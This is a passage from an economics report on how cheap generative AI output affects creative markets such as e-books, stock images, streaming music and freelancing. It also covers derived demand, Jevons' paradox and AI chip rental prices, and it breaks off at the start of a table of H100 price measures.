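Obvious flaws used to stop buyers from treating AI pictures as interchangeable with human-made ones, but most people can no longer spot the difference. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that US adults spotted images from early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to guessing. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that players of an online quiz were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements. The two studies used different images, so their rates are not directly comparable.

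People seem to be no better at recognizing AI-generated music. In a blind test commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from a human one, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

Two pictures can be poor substitutes for each other even if nobody can tell how they were made. A journalist who needs a photograph of someone filling up a car can't use a picture of a tennis ball. People may also care how a picture was made, even if they can't see the difference. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew poll in which half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it.

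Cheap content can lower prices, take sales from existing producers or make consumers better off, and any of these can happen without the others. Suppose a designer sells 100 logos a month at $50. If rivals with AI push the price down to $20 and the designer uses AI to sell 250, customers pay less and the designer still takes in $5,000. Suppose instead that the designer works through a site that fixes the price at $50, and sales fall to 70 because some customers choose AI logos from other sellers. The designer loses $1,500 a month in revenue although no price has changed, and customers gain only from the wider choice.

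### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books on Amazon. Releases stayed around 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Travel books had nine times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022. Copyright registrations and ISBNs (the book trade's standard numbers) did not surge similarly up to 2024, so most of the new titles are probably self-published e-books.

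To find out how many of these books contained AI text, the researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through a detector made by Pangram Labs and classed a book as AI if its preview contained any text the detector flagged. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. These results look plausible, because the share would be about two thirds in late 2025 if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022.

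Amazon does not publish sales figures for individual books, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a measure of readership. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers recorded how ratings grew between February and April 2026 for books of different ages, and used this to estimate how many each book would have six years after release. AI books attracted about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books released in the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 compared with 4.46.

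The average new book therefore became less popular, but readers could still gain because, as with apps, the number of new books that find an audience can rise even as they become a smaller share of all new books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but lower down, the book at a given rank had more readers than the book at that rank used to have.

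They then estimated the effect on consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay. Their model infers each book's appeal from its readership, then calculates how much readers would lose if the AI books disappeared. Surplus is proportional to:

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

Here δ is a book's appeal, and the sum covers every book released that year. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely books compete. When σ is high, a new book mostly takes readers from other books and adds little value. The researchers set σ at 0.443, based on their earlier work.

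| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of new books, reached during the year | 30% | 45% | Over 60% |
| Gain in consumer surplus from AI books | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

In this model, tripling the number of books would raise surplus by roughly 80% if the new books were as appealing as the old ones. The actual gain was much smaller because few people read most of the AI books. The estimate for 2025 is 3.2% if σ is set at 0.75 instead, and 9.8% if it is set at 0.25.

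In the first version of the paper, published in January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the potential gain at a quarter to a half. That version did not use an AI detector, and it estimated a long-run effect rather than a single year's gain. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest. The evidence now best supports a small benefit to readers, although the data end in 2025 and AI books were becoming more popular. In eight narrower categories, AI books had 89% fewer ratings than human-written books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025.

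AI books in the detection sample cost $7.93 on average, compared with $16.53 for human-written ones, so part of the gain to readers comes from low prices. Some of the price difference arises because AI is more common in some categories than others. The researchers did not test whether human authors had cut their prices in response to AI books.

Authors who had published before AI tools spread released more books from 2024 onwards, and the number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same. Authors' incomes may still have fallen, since an author might publish more often to make up for earning less per book.

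Most of the gap in popularity between AI and human-written books arises because less successful authors use AI more. More than 40% of recent books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, the more successful ones were less likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was 35% to 40% as large as the overall gap, so AI still seems to make an author's books less appealing.

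### Stock images at a fixed price

Stock-image sites sell businesses, bloggers and journalists the right to use ready-made pictures. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest. The site began accepting AI images in December 2022 if sellers labelled them, but still banned AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. The researchers could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images were now allowed, with brand names such as Starbucks, where they were not.

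The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the brand markets from the change in the others. If uploads rose from 40 to 90 a month for ordinary search terms and from 40 to 44 for brands, they would attribute 46 of the 50 extra images to the new policy. They collected about 3.3 million images across 1,841 search terms. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the newest estimates.

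| Effect of allowing AI images | Whole market | Human-made images only |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The market grew, but total sales by artists who did not use AI fell by more than a quarter. The number of these artists fell by about the same proportion, so those who stayed probably sold about as much each as before. The quality of human-made images rose slightly, which suggests that the artists who left tended to make weaker work. Quality was measured with a model trained on sales before the policy change to predict whether an image would sell.

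These estimates differ considerably from those in the 2025 version, in which total sales rose by 39% and the number of images by 78%. Brand pictures are also an imperfect comparison, because buyers had used 82% of new images in those markets before the change, compared with 24% in the others. Some artists may have moved to brand pictures because of AI competition, which would make the losses elsewhere look larger than they were.

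The study cannot show whether AI lowers prices, because the site charges the same for every image and kept that policy when it began accepting AI images. An artist receives 33% of the net price, or about $1 an image if the buyer pays $30 a month for ten. With prices fixed, human artists as a group lost income through fewer sales. Buyers got a wider choice at the same price, while the site and the sellers of AI images gained business. Goldberg and Lam did not calculate how much the wider choice was worth to buyers. The newer work finds that AI images tend to resemble one another, which may limit their value. It also finds that human artists have moved into niches.

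*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) finds that human illustrators also uploaded less to Pixiv, a site for sharing anime and manga-style work, after image generators arrived. The decline was greatest among those drawing characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon. Illustrators who faced more AI competition began to avoid the tags common on AI pictures and to draw from a wider range of fictional worlds. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists on the site had adopted AI themselves.

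Books may have escaped this displacement because readers often look for a particular author, while someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball seldom cares who made it. The studies also measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel count the books existing authors release, while the stock-image study also measures sales. A fall in human authors' sales could take some time to show up in the number of books they release.

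### Half of uploads, a sliver of listening

Wendel reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks each day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all new music it receives. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of what people play.

Part of this gap would exist even if listeners had no preference. Upload figures cover only new music, while listening is spread across decades of releases. Suppose a service starts with 100 million older tracks and adds 180,000 a day, half of them made with AI. After a year, AI tracks would make up only about a fifth of the catalogue. Most new songs by unknown musicians also get few listeners, however they were made.

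Deezer's policy also reduces listening to AI music. It labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so users mostly have to find them by searching or following a link. The low share of listening therefore doesn't measure how popular AI music would be if Deezer promoted it like other music.

Even the 1% to 3% of plays that go to AI music includes many that nobody listened to. Streaming services pay for plays, so a fraudster can upload thousands of cheap tracks and have software play them. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes such plays from royalty payments. If that rate still applied, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Because fraudsters can make money from tracks without an audience, a surge in uploads is poor evidence that musicians face more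 competition for listeners.

AI music nevertheless reaches many people in small amounts. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large playlist is enough to count, so AI music could still be a very small share of what the new Deezer users listen to.

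### Freelance work

Freelancers set or negotiate their own prices, so price changes can be visible in their markets even when they are hidden on stock-image sites. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a Chinese site where customers commission artists. In October 2022, hackers leaked an image model from NovelAI, a company whose model could draw only anime-style pictures. The leak let anyone run it for almost nothing. The paper uses 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 to compare commissions for anime characters with commissions for wallpaper, which the model could not produce.

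The paper reports that the average price of anime commissions fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These percentages are inconsistent, because 121% more orders at 36% of the old price would bring in about 20% less revenue. They would be consistent if the paper presents changes in logarithms as percentages. In that case, the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

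Some of the fall in price may come from a change in what customers ordered. Most of the growth was in cheap pictures for personal use, while prices and orders for commercial work stayed fairly stable. If a site handles 10 commercial orders at $100 and 10 personal orders at $20, the average price is $60. Another 30 personal orders at $20 would lower the average to $36 without anyone cutting a price.

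Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of later orders, whereas many new sellers arrived on the stock-image site. A customer who commissions a picture has to trust the artist to deliver it, which may favour artists with a record on the site. But the data cover only about four months after the leak, when newcomers had had little time to build a reputation and image generators were much weaker than today's.

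Demand for other freelance work has also fallen. Demirci and co-authors (2025) compared jobs that AI can easily automate with jobs that need manual skills. Malo and colleagues report weaker demand for the jobs that AI can easily automate. This comparison helps separate the effect of AI from a general downturn in freelancing, but it does not show whether customers did the work themselves with AI, hired someone elsewhere or dropped the project.

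Company results are more recent but have no such comparison group. Fiverr, which runs a marketplace for freelance services, had 11.7% fewer active buyers in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier (Fiverr, 2025). Its marketplace revenue fell by only 2%, and total revenue rose by 8.3% because of its other services. The marketplace has since shrunk faster, with active buyers down 21.9% and revenue down 15.5% in the latest yearly comparison, though spending per buyer rose. Fiverr's rival Upwork declined less.

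Average spending per buyer can rise even if freelancers can't charge more. If 40 customers spend $50 each and 60 spend $500, the average is $320. If 20 of the $50 customers leave, the average rises to about $388, although nobody has paid more. Fiverr attributes its increase to growth in complex projects and larger purchases. That would make sense if AI has taken over many simple jobs while customers still hire people for harder ones.

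The more recent figures suggest that Fiverr has also been losing customers who spend more. If the remaining buyers spent the same as before, the customers lost in the year to September 2025 had spent about a sixth as much as the average buyer, and those lost in the later period about 70% as much. Either ordinary buyers have started to leave, or those who remain have cut back. Malo and colleagues caution that the two marketplaces sell many kinds of service and that many things besides AI affect their results.

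### What buyers of content pay for

Cheap drafts can lower the cost of finished content more than the cost of finished software, because a finished picture or novel needs little upkeep. In the earlier example of a team building its own project tracker, hosting, maintenance and expected failures made up more than half the cost. A picture has almost none of those costs, so the work is nearly done once a draft is good enough.

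Some content still needs careful checking. A travel guide needs correct train times, and a stock picture of a recognisable person needs that person's legal permission. Goldberg and Lam found that human artists fared better in markets for pictures of people than in other markets, and the need for permission may be part of the reason.

Sellers of AI content may also have less legal protection against copying. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only if a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing a prompt is not sufficient. Someone who sells a picture made from a prompt alone may have no right to stop a rival from selling the same picture for less.

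Buyers may pay more when they care about a work's origin. Goldberg and Lam argue that stock-image customers pay mainly for reputable sourcing and clear copyright, which a picture they generate themselves may lack. A representative of a marketplace for 3D models told Fortune that its buyers tend to prefer human-made models because they want high quality. That preference could disappear as AI improves, but a fan who wants a song by a particular singer may not accept a copy that sounds just as good.

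A preference for human work can support a higher price only if buyers can recognise such work. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but does not tell readers. This makes it hard for little-known authors to stand out by writing their books themselves. Deezer labels AI tracks and plans, by the end of 2026, to let users exclude them from search results. In its latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. If that many people use the new setting, AI tracks will no longer reach a large part of the audience, including many listeners who could not have told them from human music.

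## When cheaper output raises or lowers the price of its inputs

Cheap AI output puts pressure on sellers of books, pictures and programs, but it can help or hurt sellers of the inputs, such as computing power, data and skilled labour. Economists studied the same problem for coal and plasterers long before AI, and their answer depends on a few elasticities.

### Derived demand

People almost always want an hour of a chip's time because it helps produce something else, which economists call derived demand. Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, gives the example of a flour mill, which people want only because they want bread.

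When a new method makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it, so producers need more inputs. But the method may also use less of an input for each unit. If a new oven halves the fuel a bakery burns per loaf, the bakery's fuel use falls unless it sells at least twice as many loaves.

### Inputs used alongside the cheap one

Suppose app studios spend half their money on drafting code and half on testing it, and AI lowers the price of drafting by 10%. An app then costs 5% less to make. If studios compete, and the cost per app doesn't depend on how many they make, app prices also fall by 5%. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers buy 7.5% more apps. Studios would then need 7.5% more testing if they tested each app as much as before.

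Studios will probably test each app slightly less, because drafting has become cheaper relative to testing. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, the figure Demirer and colleagues estimated for stages of software work. Studios then use 2.5% more drafting per hour of testing, or 1.25% more drafting and 1.25% less testing for the same number of apps. Demand for testing therefore rises by 7.5% minus 1.25%, or 6.25%.

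The same steps give the general formula. Let input A make up a share c of total cost, let e be the price elasticity of demand for the product, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between A and input B. A 1% fall in A's price lowers the product's price by c percent, which raises sales by c × e percent.

To find the effect of substitution, hold output fixed. The extra A must then make up for the missing B, so c times the percentage rise in A equals (1 − c) times the percentage fall in B. The rise and the fall also have to add up to σ percent. Both conditions hold only if the use of B falls by c × σ percent. Putting the two effects together gives:

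Change in demand for B = c × (e − σ) percent

*The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984) gives the equivalent formula for labour and capital. Sellers of B gain if customers respond to lower prices more strongly than producers replace B with A. In the earlier brass example, every unit of copper needed one unit of zinc, so σ was zero and cheaper zinc was bound to raise demand for copper.

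Testers' pay rises less if higher pay draws more people into the work. Few people can become experienced testers quickly, so suppose the supply elasticity is 0.2, meaning that a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.2% more testing. The same rise cuts demand for testing by 0.875%, because studios shift towards drafting (0.125%) and more expensive apps sell less (0.75%). Each 1% rise in pay therefore closes 1.075 percentage points of the 6.25% gap, so pay has to rise by about 5.8%.

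If A's price falls by x percent and the supply elasticity of B is s, the formula is:

Change in B's price = c × (e − σ) × x / [s + c × σ + (1 − c) × e] percent

| Demand elasticity for apps | Elasticity of substitution | Supply elasticity of testing | Demand for testing at the old pay | Testers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | +6.25% | +5.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 5 | +6.25% | +1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.75% | −2.0% |
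| 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 | −2.5% | −1.3% |

With a supply elasticity of 5, the extra demand mostly creates more work rather than higher pay, and studios buy about 5.3% more testing. If lower prices barely increase the number of apps customers want, demand for testers falls. It also falls if agents learn to do much of the testing, which would raise the elasticity of substitution to about 2, even if customers want as many extra apps as before.

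The supply elasticity to use also depends on how widely AI spreads. Many industries need testers, and Marshall calls the sum of their needs composite demand. If drafting became cheaper only for app studios, they might need to raise pay only slightly to hire testers away from banks. When drafting gets cheaper for banks too, both compete for the same testers, and pay may have to rise more.

These formulas work best for small changes, but AI prices have fallen a lot. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* points out that the standard derivations wrongly treat cost shares as constant. If the price of drafting fell by 90% while testers' pay stayed the same, drafting's share of costs would drop from 50% to about 15%. Another 1% fall in the price of drafting would then raise demand for testing by only 0.19%, compared with 0.63% at the start, so much of the benefit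 to testers comes early.

Hamermesh adds that the effect on sales applies to a single firm or industry. In a whole economy at full employment, total output may be roughly fixed, so only substitution remains and a fall in the price of A would reduce demand for B. But AI may also raise total output, so the economy-wide effect on demand for B probably lies between these two cases.

### Inputs that do more work per hour

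An input can also become more productive itself. Better software may let the same chip produce twice as many tokens an hour, so each token needs half as much chip time. An owner who still charges by the GPU-hour (one hour's rental of one AI chip) then gains only if customers want more than twice as many tokens.

Suppose each GPU-hour yields a times as much useful output as before, and computing is the only cost. If the hourly rent changes by a factor r, the price of output changes by a factor r/a, and customers buy (r/a)^(−e) times as much. Because each unit takes only 1/a as many GPU-hours, the number of hours they need changes by a factor a^(e−1) × r^(−e). Chip owners supply r^s times as many hours. The two quantities are equal when:

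r = a^((e − 1)/(s + e))

If output per hour doubles and the supply elasticity is 0.2, the rent rises by 23% when the demand elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 13% when it is 0.8. Customers gain in both cases, because the price of output falls by 39% in the first and 56% in the second. At a demand elasticity of 1, the rent doesn't change, because customers buy twice as much at half the price and need the same number of hours.

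When chips are easy to add, efficiency changes the number of hours people rent more than it changes the rental price. With a supply elasticity of 5 and a demand elasticity of 1.5, the rental price rises by about 5% and owners rent out 31% more hours.

### Jevons on coal

In 1865, when people hoped that better engines would make Britain's coal last longer, the economist William Stanley Jevons made the best-known argument that efficiency increases consumption. In *The Coal Question*, he calls it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it.

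Jevons argues that when blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract investors, who build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the furnaces together burn more coal than before, although each burns less. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold.

Industrialisation probably contributed to that rise, since it would have greatly increased demand for iron even without the gain in efficiency. If efficiency alone had caused the rise and coal prices had stayed the same, the elasticity in the chip formula would have to be about 3. Demand for iron itself would have to be even more sensitive to price, because coal was only part of the cost of iron.

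Jevons does not claim that greater efficiency increases coal use everywhere. He leaves out household fires, which burned about a third of Britain's coal, because most of the coal families saved would stay in the ground for later generations. He also concedes that a single industry may use less coal after becoming more efficient, but he expects its growth to stimulate other industries, which would then use more.

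Some uses of an input begin only after it can be used more efficiently. Jevons writes that Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which wasted most of its heat, "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Similarly, an AI task that costs $50 in tokens and saves someone $10 uses no computing power, but people may run it every day once it costs $9.

### Is demand for computing elastic?

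Nobody has a good estimate of the long-run elasticity for AI computing. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collect several estimates for ordinary cloud computing, and *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes a range in order to project energy use. The last column of the table shows the chip formula's results for these figures, with output per hour doubled and a supply elasticity of 0.2.

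| Source of the figure | Demand elasticity | Implied change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | +10% |
| A recent study of several groups of rented cloud machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | −27% to −3% |
| A study of guaranteed and interruptible cloud machines | 0.5 | −39% |
| Assumption for AI computing | 0.2 to 0.7 | −75% to −21% |

Most of these figures and most estimates for the token market are below 1, so greater efficiency alone would lower chip rents. But the cloud studies provide little evidence about AI, and customers may respond more over several years than researchers can observe in the short run.

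*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* defends its low figures by pointing out that computing and electricity make up a small part of the value of AI services. This reasoning is sound because people mostly buy tokens to make something else, so the elasticity of demand for computing depends partly on demand for the finished product. Hamermesh's formula gives computing's own-price elasticity as c × E + (1 − c) × σ, where c is computing's share of the finished product's cost, E is the elasticity of demand for that product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs.

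In the app studio example, with an elasticity of 1.5 for apps and 0.25 for substitution, the elasticity for computing is only 0.375 if computing is 10% of the cost of an app, and still only 0.875 if it is 50%. More efficient chips would command a higher rent only if computing exceeded 60% of the cost. Demand for computing can therefore be inelastic even when demand for the finished product is elastic.

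*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that demand from reasoning models is virtually unbounded because more computing keeps giving better answers through longer reasoning and more self-correction. That may be true, but unbounded demand can still be inelastic. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows without limit as the price falls, but a hundredfold fall in price raises use only tenfold, so total spending drops by 90%. The effect on spending depends on how quickly the value of extra computing declines, as well as whether it ever reaches zero.

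Hull and Sattath apply the same logic to electricity. They study a proposal to reward Bitcoin miners for useful calculations, such as those behind AI, instead of calculations with no other use. The reward acts as a subsidy for useful computing. In one example with elastic demand, the price of useful computing falls by a sixth and its use rises by 50%. Total electricity use rises by 20%, even though the wasteful mining has stopped. With inelastic demand, total electricity use would fall, but by less than the amount the wasteful mining had consumed.

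### Better models create new demand

Both formulas assume that only the price changes, while the amount customers would buy at any given price stays the same. A more capable model can do jobs that the old one couldn't do at any price, so customers want more output even if the price stays the same. Economists call this an outward shift in demand.

A modest increase in demand can outweigh the effect of efficiency on rent. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, doubling output per GPU-hour lowered the rent by 13%. If the new model also makes customers want 50% more output at every price, the rent rises by 31%. A 15% increase in demand would leave the rent unchanged. Chips can therefore be expensive even if low estimates of price elasticity are correct, particularly since falling prices explain only a small part of the growth in token use since 2024.

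Confusing the effect of lower token prices with the effect of better models can reverse the forecast for chip rents. If the token price halves and use triples, attributing all the growth to the lower price gives an elasticity of about 1.6, which implies that efficiency raises rents. If better models would have doubled use anyway, the elasticity is only about 0.6, which implies that efficiency lowers them.

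More capable models can also reduce demand for inputs. A model that solves a problem on the first attempt instead of the fifth uses less computing power, and one that tests its own code can do some of the work of human testers.

### Scarcity rent

Marshall uses a plasterers' strike to show how high the price of a scarce input can rise. Suppose a house sells for $300,000, of which $10,000 goes to plasterers and $290,000 to everyone else. A strike cuts the number of houses by 10%, and buyers bid the price up to $315,000. If the other inputs still cost $290,000, builders can pay plasterers who are still working up to $25,000 a house.

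If those plasterers would have done the job for $10,000, the other $15,000 is scarcity rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep an input in supply. They can collect it because training more plasterers takes time, and they lose it once enough new plasterers enter the trade.

Marshall lists four conditions that make such a price rise large:

- Producers have no good substitute for the input.
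- Buyers will pay much more for the product rather than go without it.
- The input is a small part of the product's cost, so even a big increase in its price hardly affects sales.
- Sellers of other inputs accept less when production falls, as bricklayers might if they had no other work.

How much a rise in the price of computing power hurts a buyer depends on how much of its revenue the buyer spends on it. Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so a sharp rise in chip rents would hurt it badly. Salesforce spends so little of its revenue on Anthropic's tokens that it could pay twice as much for them without having to raise its own prices much.

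A shortage of an input can raise its price, and so can a fall in the cost of the inputs used with it, but under different conditions. Inelastic demand for houses helps plasterers during a strike, because people still buy houses at higher prices, whereas inelastic demand for apps hurts testers when drafting gets cheaper, because customers don't buy many more apps.

### Complementary assets

An input can also be expensive because an innovator cannot do business without it. The economist David Teece examined this in a 1986 paper on why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the case of EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

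Teece's explanation begins with how easily rivals can copy an invention. If a patent or a well-kept secret protects it, the inventor has time to acquire whatever else is needed to sell it. If rivals can easily copy it, profits depend on complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support.

These assets give their owners different amounts of bargaining power. Most of the equipment for making running shoes is generic, so a shoe designer who dislikes one factory's terms can find another. A specialised asset depends on the innovation, or the innovation depends on it. Teece calls an asset cospecialised when the dependence runs both ways, as it did between Mazda's rotary engine and the special shops needed to repair it.

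Firms gain little from specialised factories or sales networks while they are still trying out different designs. Once one design becomes standard, firms compete on price and volume, and access to those factories and networks becomes critical.

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies Teece's ideas to generative AI and predicts a market with a few large firms. Entrants may be able to copy a model, but they also need infrastructure and capabilities that established firms control. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* similarly argues that AI labs will find lasting profits by building themselves into customers' operations and making it costly to leave. Most of the profit would then come from layers closer to the user than chips and models.

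AI chips fit awkwardly into this scheme. They are generic for most purposes, since the same chip can run many firms' models, but they can still be scarce for years if new factories are slow to build. Teece thinks generic equipment is almost always available. While chips are scarce, their owners earn a scarcity rent. New factories will eventually reduce that rent, but the owner of a specialised asset may keep its advantage even after supply has caught up.

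### Making someone else's product cheap

A firm can try to make its complements cheaper instead of waiting for their prices to fall. Spolsky advised companies to do this by commoditising their complements, but the idea was not new. According to *Laws of Tech*, it probably came from a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. The examples on Joel on Software show both how the strategy works and how it can fail.

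IBM built its personal computer from standard parts and published how they connected. Other firms could then make memory cards and other add-ins, which became cheap and helped sell computers. IBM had commoditised these complements of its computer, but Microsoft soon commoditised the computer itself.

Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the server software that delivers web pages. Cheaper browsers brought more people to the web and raised demand for everyone's servers, but Netscape had no way to keep that demand for itself. Its server business did poorly, and a later owner dropped it.

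Sun Microsystems sold computers, so it made sense for the company to fund free office software that would run on them. But Sun also developed Java, which lets programmers write a program once and run it on any maker's machine, and this made Sun's own hardware easier to replace. Spolsky asks where Sun would make money once both hardware and software were cheap.

A large technology company could use the strategy on AI models. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" giant that releases models freely to weaken its rivals. A cloud company, for instance, might give away a good model to rent out more chips. It would gain most if rival clouds had no spare chips or its customers found it hard to leave. If the free model needed much less computing power than the models it replaced, the company could rent out fewer chip hours than before.

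### When AI suppliers have market power

Both formulas assume that competing firms pass lower costs on to customers. Firms with market power may also do this. For example, a lab that always charges twice its costs will halve its price when its costs halve, so its sales will respond as they would under competition. The formulas fail when the price depends on something other than cost, such as what customers would pay for the next best option.

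Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a foreign monopolist that sells AI to firms making competing products. The monopolist charges a usage fee for each unit the firms produce and can add a fixed access fee. Firms adopt AI only if it is at least as profitable as their old method, so the highest usage fee they will accept falls as the access fee rises. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier.

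Suppose the old method uses $4 of skilled labour and $6 of unskilled labour per unit, and AI replaces the unskilled labour. With no access fee, the AI monopolist can charge a usage fee of up to $6 a unit. If it also charges an access fee equal to a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs, the highest usage fee the firm will accept drops to $4, assuming wages stay the same and the elasticity of substitution between firms' products is 2. Capping only the usage fee would leave the monopolist free to raise the access fee, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both.

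The monopolist in this model typically charges as much as the frontier allows. If the computing cost per unit fell from $2 to $1, the monopolist would have little reason to lower its fee. Firms would sell no more than before, so demand for testers and data would not rise. If the saving came from more efficient chips, the monopolist would need only half as many GPU-hours, and chip rents would fall even if customers would have bought far more at a lower price.

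Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also face higher prices. In a standard model, a higher AI price helps these workers because firms hire some of them back. Athey and Scott Morton assume that a firm either adopts AI completely or not at all, so a small increase in the fee restores no jobs but makes the products these workers buy more expensive. The access fees that firms pay also discourage new businesses, which leaves customers with less choice.

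So far, AI labs have faced more competition than a single monopolist would. *Concentrating Intelligence* describes fierce competition among the leading developers, although it warns that the advantages of size may concentrate the market. The price of a given level of capability has fallen so fast that labs must have passed some of their savings on to customers. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative, which Athey and Scott Morton agree can limit what a dominant lab charges.

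Evidence from other firms is mixed. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI, but it also finds that sales were more concentrated where a few firms dominated AI innovation. These are correlations, and large firms may simply be better placed to invest in AI.

The assumption of competition is weakest further up the supply chain. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, and by Akimitsu's measure, advanced chip packaging has the equivalent of little more than one seller. A dominant supplier can expand slowly when demand rises, keeping prices high for longer than it takes to build a factory.

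## The price of computing power

Rents for AI chips rose steeply in 2026, even as the tokens those chips produce got cheaper. The companies that rent out these chips range from the largest cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, to smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. Most price reports cover four Nvidia chips: the H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the faster B200 and B300, from its successor, Blackwell.

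### How customers rent chips

A customer can rent one chip for an hour or reserve tens of thousands for five years. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, divides the market mainly by contract length.

| Arrangement | Length | Typical customers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible | Until the owner wants the chip back | Anyone whose job can stop and restart | Well below on-demand |
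| On-demand | By the hour | Developers and small firms | Posted by the provider, which seldom changes it |
| Mid-term contract | Three months to about three years | Startups and smaller AI labs | Negotiated in private |
| Long commitment | Four or five years | Large AI labs | Negotiated in private, often for a whole cluster |

Cloud companies use "spot" to mean rental that can be interrupted, although traders use the word for any immediate rental. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that in November 2026, interruptible chips of the H100's era typically cost 46% less to rent than the same provider's on-demand chips. Interruptions reduce this saving. If a job costs $1,000 on demand and interruptions waste a fifth of its computing time, running it on interruptible chips takes 25% more hours and costs about $675.

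Most of the money comes from contracts. Customers usually pay about a quarter of the price in advance, and most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year. A long commitment may cover a cluster that draws 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The neocloud can borrow against the promised rent. Sometimes a big cloud company signs the lease and sublets to the AI lab, because lenders trust the cloud company's credit more than the lab's.

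Some very large customers can leave their contracts more easily. Anthropic and Google rent chips from SpaceX on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*).

### Why the price measures disagree

An on-demand price can stay the same while the market tightens. Suppose a provider offers 100 chips at $3 an hour each, and customers go from using 60 to using all 100. Demand has risen by two thirds, but anyone who records only the posted price sees no change. SemiAnalysis finds that providers often adjust posted prices only after contract prices have moved.

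SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines an hourly average of many sellers' prices with a survey of contracts. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the index for the H100 chip fell from $2.84 to $2.80 an hour. Over the same months, the midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and on-demand H100s sold out.

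Posted prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Posted prices can also be lower than the market rate. In November, the median posted price for an H200 was $4.61 according to Sarı, while Parekh puts the market rate at $6.53.

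| Measure | Method | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
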